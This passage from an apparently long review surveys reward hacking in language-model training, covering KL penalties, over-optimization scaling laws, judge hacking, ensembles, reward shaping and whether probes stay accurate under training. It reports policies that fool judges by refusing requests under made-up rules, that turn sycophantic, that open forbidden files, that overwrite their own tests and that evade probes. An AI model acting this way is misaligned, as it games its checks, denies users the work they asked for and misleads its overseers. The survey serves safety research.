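| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
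| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic environments, though, the ordinary KL penalty did so by keeping the policy little or no better than the reference. For chatbots that answer once, comparing situations adds nothing, because the only situation is the prompt. The small advantage there comes from the chi-squared divergence alone and is not much larger than the variation between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing situations to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

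Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in these environments, so the researchers train a second network alongside the policy to estimate it. The penalty therefore depends on a network that keeps changing, even though the reference policy stays frozen. The theory also sets the coefficient at the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), but developers rarely know r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework with robust optimization, which generally means planning for the worst case consistent with what is known.

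### A steeper penalty for preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion about learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization trains a policy on such comparisons without a separate reward model, using the logarithm of π/π_ref as an implicit reward. Huang and colleagues add the ratio itself:

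$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

This amounts to penalizing the KL and chi-squared divergences together. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For the one-in-10,000 hack with an advantage of 1, this reduces the optimal hack rate from 69% to 0.09% at β = 0.1, and from 99.998% to 0.18% at β = 0.05.

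Huang and colleagues give an example in which this prevents a mistake that the data cannot correct. The reference model gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All other answers are worth 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learned reward may have their values swapped.

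With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. Its true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255, so it is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy gives that answer 3% of the time and has a true reward of 0.47. With a better β of around 0.22, the policy under the KL penalty alone still reaches only 0.42. The gap is modest here, but Huang and colleagues prove that the KL method's remaining loss shrinks exponentially more slowly as the data grow.

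Their general guarantee is that, with enough comparisons, the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model gives often enough. It assumes that preferences follow a standard statistical model and that the policy can represent the optimum. It doesn't cover answers the reference model rarely gives. The steeper penalty limits an excellent answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 as much as it limits the hack, so it also restricts how much a policy can improve on its reference model.

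### Image generation, where the penalty helped

The ordinary KL penalty works well under favourable conditions. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which creates images by removing noise in steps. The method adds randomness so that the result of each step follows a normal distribution. The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is then the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance. Training software can calculate this exactly at each step, which avoids the problems of estimating a gradient from sampled tokens.

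Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at writing requested text inside images rose from 59% to 92%. Four automatic measures of image quality stayed almost the same on a separate set of prompts. On a third task, where a model of human preferences supplied the reward, removing the KL penalty left image quality intact but made the images for a given prompt look alike, a loss of variety that Korbak and colleagues predict for unpenalized training.

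The researchers chose coefficients that kept the divergence small and nearly constant. With a suitable coefficient, the policy preserved image quality and eventually matched the reward of an unpenalized policy, but it took longer to train. They conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, contrary to what *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found for language models.

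The rewards may be part of the explanation. The rewards for objects and text came from fixed rules and could not exceed 1, which ruled out enormous errors in the policy's favour. The reference model already made good images, and a policy can add a missing object without changing the rest of the picture much. But the evidence for unchanged quality comes mostly from other models' scores, so it could miss problems if those models share the reward's flaws.

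### Measurements that would settle the question

Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models, which is not enough to show whether heavy tails threaten current training. Researchers could repeat the test on larger reward models, on judges that give numerical scores, and on the financial results that might serve as rewards for software agents. Profit is the most worrying of these because it has no natural upper limit.

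The test should compare how high an output scores with how improbable it was under the reference model. Improbability is −ln q, where q is the output's probability under that model. It roughly determines how much each use of the output adds to the KL divergence. Starling's best sequence gained about 2.6 points for 1,340 nats of improbability, or 0.002 points per nat. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 1,000,000 have an improbability of 27.6 nats, so the gain is at least 36,000 points per nat. As the search continues, this ratio keeps growing if the errors are heavy-tailed but stays bounded if they are light-tailed.

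Searching for single outputs can make a reward look safer than it is. Thousands of similar outputs may exploit the same flaw, and their combined probability can be far higher than that of the best one. Researchers would need to estimate the probability of families of high-scoring outputs. They would also need people to grade those outputs, since a very high score is harmless if the answer deserves it. Researchers could then use the grades to determine whether the reward's errors are independent of quality.

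For pass-or-fail rewards, measuring what fraction of the reference model's passing answers on each task are hacks before training is more useful than measuring KL divergence. Developers could sample answers that the verifier accepts and check them by hand. They could start with the hardest tasks, because if the model rarely solves a task correctly, most of its passes may be hacks.

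## Can a policy outrun a frozen reward model or judge?

A policy can usually outrun a frozen reward model or judge, given enough training. Developers therefore need to know how high the true reward can rise before over-optimization sets in, and how much optimization that takes.

### Measuring the peak

Measuring the true reward is expensive because it comes from human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and froze them. They then optimized a policy against each small model and used the gold model only to check the results.

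They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge". From 100 samples it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

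$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations. The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast further optimization reduces the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. That is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it looks like this:

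| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, but reaching that point by sampling takes a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

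The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gain at the peak is b times d. The peak is much more sensitive to b than to a. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats. The curve's formula can't hold for very small divergences, because its slope at zero is infinite.

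Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than sampling to reach the same gold reward, about ten times more according to Lambert in *Lecture 9*, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the result substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times changed nothing.

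Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model any faster. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it does not establish a trend.

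The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at any given divergence, so the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They also thought the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could do so.

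The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

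### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with modern language models. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then froze each judge and trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against it for up to 1,200 steps.

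Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it severely. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 experiments, but they still fell.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would help. They trained a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and it hacked the judge in much the same way each time.

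Those weights were probably too small to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. The earlier one-in-10,000 hack, which had a reward advantage of 1, took over once β fell below about 0.109, and every weight in this sweep is below that. The comparison is roughly fair because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards to a standard deviation of 1. GRPO also usually applies a weaker form of the penalty, and with that form the same hack would reach a probability of about 90% even at β = 0.1. The sweep is strong evidence that the weights developers commonly use are too small, but a larger penalty might still work, though it might also prevent most of the improvement.

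The reasoning judges seemed at first to solve the problem, because policies trained against them also kept improving according to the gold judge. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why, and saw that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. In one example, a user wanted at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, saying that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy consistently.

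The judges already had instructions to look for answers written to win a high score, and rewriting those instructions to describe this particular trick did not help. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where another model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. An 8-billion-parameter policy can therefore learn to fool judges much more capable than itself. This is the deliberate-looking manipulation that the 2022 paper was not expected to capture.

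Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 is perfect) | Policies' gold scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose, by fooling the gold judge |
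| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose, by fooling the gold judge |

Only policies trained with judges that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning could fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning makes a judge more effective. Another reading is that the smaller judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same tricks worked on both. Either way, the rising gold scores are not evidence that the policies improved. An experiment that uses one model as the final measure of quality can miss the worst kind of hacking, and this limitation also applies to the 2022 results.

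### Failures in deployed products

Real users provide a check that does not depend on another model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement and tested each released version on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who used them at all, how much they used them (depth).

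Two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on conversations with internal testers, scored each version against its predecessor. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons under the first model but only 43.7% under the second. In the live test, version 12 raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Both versions used far more emojis than earlier ones.

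The team now watches both reward models and treats a wide gap between them, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. It keeps win rates below 65% and aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. The limits are sensible, but the team based them on a single failure and changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time. The reference model was a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so the run also isn't a clean test of a frozen KL anchor.

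Comparing two reward models works best when their errors differ. Lambert describes an earlier version of the idea at Anthropic, which split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. A widening gap between the two scores reveals errors particular to the model the policy was optimized against, but not a preference for flattery that both models learned from the same kind of rater.

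Live tests can share that weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model agreed with almost anything users said. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main reward signals. Benchmark results looked good, and users in the live test preferred the new model. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Meta's live test caught a bad update because Meta's reward models had drifted away from what users liked, but the flaw in the GPT-4o update was something users liked and developers did not want.

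### Combining several frozen reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that an answer which fools one will not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With invented scores, and half the variance subtracted, the three rules work as follows:

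| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fools one model | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Averaging the five models' scores still favours the answer that fools one model. The other two rules for combining scores reject that answer, but no rule can reject an answer that fools all five models.

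Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setting like that of the 2022 experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimization. Their final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Part of that advantage arises because the comparison was made at the end of the search, after the gold reward with a single model had declined.

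Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which caused no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same protection and lost a good deal of performance. In the tests with the wrong labels, the cautious ensembles matched or beat the single model at every weight. Ensembles therefore seem to raise peak performance as well as delay the decline, because even a well-chosen penalty did not let the single model overtake them.

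Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute by giving one network three separate output layers, and reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. But three outputs from one network probably share more of their errors than three separate networks do, and an ensemble cannot catch shared errors.

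### Bounding the reward

Another remedy is to limit how much a very high score is worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

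When a reward model is trained on pairwise preferences, the sigmoid of the difference between the policy's score and the reference's score is the model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer is better. If this probability is used as the reward, the reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the policy leads by 1 point, and 0.982 when it leads by 4. It can't exceed 1, however large the lead.

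Sigmoid shaping shrinks a hack's advantage but never changes which of two answers scores higher against the same reference, so a hack that scored best still scores best. Suppose an honest answer leads the reference by 1 point and a hack leads it by 4. The hack's advantage is 3 points before shaping and 0.25 after. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the hack by about 10 trillion without shaping and by 12 with it. If the hack started at one in 10,000 answers, shaping would keep it at about 0.12%. At β = 0.02, it would reach about 97% even with shaping. Shaping therefore works like a stronger KL penalty that applies mainly to the highest scores.

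Fu and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often each trained policy beat the starting model, after correcting for length:

| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the average | 0.0% |
| From a reward model made by averaging the weights of several | 60.7% |
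| Rescaled to run from the lowest to the highest score so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the average score, so the policy can keep increasing its score in the same way. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in this setting, unlike in the judge study.

These figures show which methods avoided collapse by the end of training, not which would have done best at its peak. A policy trained on the unchanged reward might have done reasonably well if the researchers had stopped it sooner. Fu and colleagues claim that the sigmoid delays collapse, which widens the period in which stopping gives a good model. Some of the benefit also comes from more stable training. Their main algorithm trains a second network to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make those predictions unreliable. The sigmoid helped less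 with GRPO, which has no such network.

### Stopping at the peak

Early stopping can't raise peak quality, but it lets developers save a model close to that peak. To do so, they need a quality measure that the policy isn't optimizing. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after several declines in a row on a separate evaluation and returning to the best saved model. In a simulator, this rule cut short 1.5% of healthy runs. A simpler rule, which stopped runs once they reached a set amount of progress, cut short about 65% of healthy runs. A simulator can show that the rule seldom reacts to noise, but it can't show that real evaluations fall when a policy starts to hack.

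In the judge study, a developer watching gpt-oss-120b's scores would have seen them rise quickly just as the policy learned to refuse requests, and would have had a good reason to keep training. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, which needs no extra evaluation. This seems to work with their bounded reward, but policies in the judge study reached the judge's maximum score only after they had begun to hack it. Meta's limit on win rates is also a form of early stopping, but it ends training while the proxy is still rising.

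### How many errors the policy can reach, and how long it searches

A policy outruns a frozen judge when it finds answers that the judge overrates. The risk depends mostly on how common such answers are among those the policy can produce and how many answers training tries. Suppose a judge wrongly gives its top score to one in 1,000 of a policy's answers. The chance of sampling at least one of these is 1% with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. If the judge made a tenth as many errors, ten times as many samples would carry the same risk. Reinforcement learning finds these errors sooner than repeated sampling alone, because rewarding one makes similar ones more common.

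The error rate has to be measured on what the policy writes now, because a reward model can quickly go out of date, which is one reason developers retrain them. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to late September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% from a batch about a month later. For comparisons made during live chats, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The characters, users and prompts may have changed as well as the policy, so the drop may not all be due to training.

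The starting model also affects which behaviors a policy can learn. In the judge study, only the Llama policy learned a version of the trick that did so well on Arena-Hard. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not, although they trained against the same judges.

As for the length of the search, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about at most 2M of those answers. Only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, so the data help the policy choose among about 2pM candidates. If K is the KL divergence the policy may use, its gain in true reward is at most:

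$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose p is 1% and the developers have 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 7.6, so no policy can gain more than 3.9 standard deviations. Divergence beyond 7.6 nats only gives the policy more room to exploit errors, without raising that limit. Ten times as much data would extend the useful divergence by just 2.3 nats and raise the limit by 14%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the result may not hold exactly for reinforcement learning. Developers also don't know p, and the theory doesn't account for real reward models' ability to generalize to answers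 outside their data. The formula is more useful for estimating how much extra data will help than for setting an exact limit.

Finding no exploit in a search of one length is also weak evidence that a longer search would find none. The strategy that fooled the gold judge became common only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a developer who tested the policy at step 600 might have seen it slowly improving.

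## Can a model change what a fixed probe reads?

Training can change what a fixed probe reads, and it does so fastest when the probe reads the policy's own hidden states and the gradient passes through the probe. A linear probe constrains only one direction in those states, so critics are right to worry that training will make the probe inaccurate in this design. Blocking the gradient has preserved most of the probe's accuracy in experiments so far. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model is a stronger safeguard because it fixes the score of any given text, though the policy can still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly.

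### Three designs on the same task

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared these designs directly in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target and tells the model not to open a second file, which contains the target. The model can still earn full reward honestly, because the target is always the lowest number in the range.

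Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. Within ten updates, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward in three ways. After 150 updates, they tested the original probe, which had started at 98% accuracy:

| Hidden states the probe read in training | Gradient through the score | Original probe's accuracy | New probe's accuracy |
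|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | Yes | 57% | 97–98% |
| The policy's own | No | 87–90% | 97–98% |
| A frozen model's | No | 87–90% | 97–98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the gradient had made the original probe almost useless. Yet all three designs stopped the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96–98% of attempts. A probe can therefore fail even when training has removed the behaviour it was built to detect. A penalty based on a random direction did nothing to prevent cheating, so the improvement depended on what the probe measured.

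The honest behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, which had a similar forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes, the model trained without a probe in 99%, and every model trained with a probe in at most 0.4%. Honest solutions reached 71% with the frozen model's probe and 48% to 60% with the policy's own. But the frozen model was the larger Qwen3.6-35B, so the difference may come from using a more capable model rather than from freezing it.

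The accuracy test ran each trained model on the same text, which the original model had written. This isolates changes in the hidden states, but it doesn't measure how well the probe would judge text written by the trained models.

### Adding the gradient back

Fel and colleagues also trained two models to stop giving harmful answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. Here the internal score supplied the whole reward, with a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. The results for Mistral show what each design cost:

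| Training signal | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Original probe's AUROC | Unseen safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 91% |
| Updated probe on the policy, with gradient | 0.16 | 0.64 | 91% |
| Direction on the policy, without gradient | 0.01 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Direction on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 67% |

AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last two rows, the score came from a direction computed as the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and safe answers. This direction was recomputed after every update in the first of those rows and kept fixed in the second.

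These rows differ in more than the gradient, but a further test isolated the gradient's effect. The researchers started with a harm penalty computed on the frozen copy, then added a second penalty that passed a gradient through a fixed probe on the policy's own activations. On Mistral, this lowered the fixed probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67, and on Llama the figure fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they used the probe only as a reward, without the gradient, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

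Freezing the copy preserved the original probe no better than blocking the gradient did. Its advantage may appear only in longer runs, where slow drift can accumulate. After 400 updates with the gradient unblocked, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral had fallen to 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones and would mislead anyone still using it as a monitor. Newly fitted probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. These harmfulness results come from one random seed per setting, although the pattern appeared in both models and in the number game.

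The direction of a concept can also move without breaking a probe, so rotation alone doesn't show that the probe has failed. On Mistral, training on the frozen copy's reward rotated the average difference between harmful and safe states by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC remained at 0.84.

### When the behaviour remains

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the same two models and passed the gradient through frozen probes. The probe penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Other researchers have trained models expressly against fixed probes on the models' own activations, and those models learned to evade some of the probes.

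This looks inconsistent with the number game, where the cheating stopped even with the gradient. The results probably differ because the two methods trained on different signals. In the number game, reinforcement learning also made low-scoring attempts more common, which taught the model to leave the forbidden file alone. The model could also earn full reward for honest solutions. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe's signal reached the model only through its activations, so training could satisfy the penalty without making safe answers more common. No experiment has yet varied the training signal while keeping the task and probe the same.

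Research on toxic language supports the same conclusion. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two training methods, one using preferences between answers and the other using a penalty whose gradient passed through the probe. Preference training better preserved the original probe's accuracy. New probes fitted after training were highly accurate in both cases, so toxicity remained linearly readable.

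Refitting the probe is a remedy when developers have labelled examples of the behaviour. It is less helpful for failures that are rare or not yet recognized. Developers also need to know when to refit, because a failed probe's scores can look reassuring.

### Drift without a probe penalty

A fixed probe can lose accuracy even when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the drop for a probe refitted at each checkpoint, which fell to 0.792.

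In other cases, a probe still ranks examples correctly, but its original threshold no longer separates them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff on problems whose answers it can't derive. In the runs where honesty collapsed, a probe fitted on the starting model still separated derivable from underivable problems, with an AUROC between about 0.90 and 0.99. A positive score was supposed to mean that the answer was derivable, but in the ten collapsed runs from one starting model, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable ones. At the original threshold of zero, the probe would have classified most problems as derivable.

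An equal shift in every probe score can disable a training penalty that applies only when the score is above a fixed threshold. The shift does no harm if training uses only the ranking of the answers. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A probe may also seem robust only because the model has hardly changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The models' activations were almost identical to those of the starting models, and a safety probe's AUROC moved by at most 0.002. The paper excludes these models from its main comparison because they changed too little to test whether a probe survives change.

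### Fewer hallucinations from a frozen copy

The most complete test of frozen-copy rewards is the work on false statements by Prasad and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and trained Gemma-3-12B-IT for 360 steps. Four probes divided the work:

| Probe | Task | AUROC on held-out examples |
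|---|---|---|
| Localization | Find the parts of an answer that make factual claims | 0.88 |
| Classification | Estimate whether each claim is false | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Grade the withdrawal of a false claim | 0.88 |
| Correction | Grade the replacement of a false claim | 0.88 |

Only the last two probes supplied rewards, and during training they read the frozen copy's activations. After training, the first two probes read the policy's own activations to find doubtful claims as the policy wrote.

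The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Most of this reduction depends on using the probes while the model writes:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections inserted into its text | 31% |
| Trained policy, with probes but corrections kept separate | 31% |
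| Trained policy, with probes and inserted corrections | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 58% |

In the full system, 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in the text that followed. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves.

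The original model already achieved 31 of the 58 points with the same probes and inserted corrections, so training accounts for about 27. Of those, about 10 come from better first drafts, 10 from a stronger effect on later text and 7 from better corrections. A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points from better first drafts.

The policy achieved this while making about as many factual claims per answer as the original model (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6). Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, and the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

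The researchers used the same Gemini-based grading system to label examples for the probes and to evaluate the result. They checked many labels by hand, but the probes could still learn an error that Gemini makes consistently, and the evaluation could miss it. They also found that repeated or severe corrections sometimes made the rest of an answer degenerate.

### Did the probes still work on the trained model?

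Prasad and colleagues conclude that the reward probes work as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original model's. Their main test used the probes to choose among 32 corrections, once with each set of activations. The chosen responses corrected or retracted almost the same share of hallucinations in both cases. This is direct evidence that training preserved the probes' ranking, but it comes from a single seed. The result would mean more with a measure of how far the activations had moved.

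The two monitoring probes also remained useful on the policy. About 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. Training never optimized against these probes, so these results are weaker evidence that probes hold up under optimization.

Goodfire also cites the gains from sampling more corrections as evidence that the probes still worked after training. But the main scaling results used samples from the original model, so they can't show whether that is true. For the trained policy, choosing the best of 32 corrections raised the total reduction only from about 57% to 58%, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty.

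According to Prasad and colleagues, the frozen copy and the rewards for natural text together made the desired behaviour easier to learn than evasion. They didn't test a version that trained on the policy's own activations, so their experiment can't show that the frozen copy was necessary. Later comparisons by Fel and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own activations might also have preserved the probes over a run of this length.

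### A model that overwrote its own tests

*Steering RL Training* used a probe to penalize a hack that ordinary training strongly rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems and checked each program by calling run_tests(). The model could hack this check by defining its own run_tests(), which replaced the real tests. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. Without a penalty, it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps and used it in 79% of answers after training. In another 14%, it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

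The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on examples from before training. Whenever it flagged an answer as a hack, the answer lost as many points as a correct solution would earn. The researchers compared it with simulated monitors, which knew the right label but sometimes reversed it at random. Each penalty had three runs:

| Monitor behind the penalty | Accuracy during training | Hacking after training | Runs that learned to hack |
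|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | About 0% | 0 |
| Simulated monitor | 90% | 15% | 1 |
| Probe | 80% | 0% | 0 |

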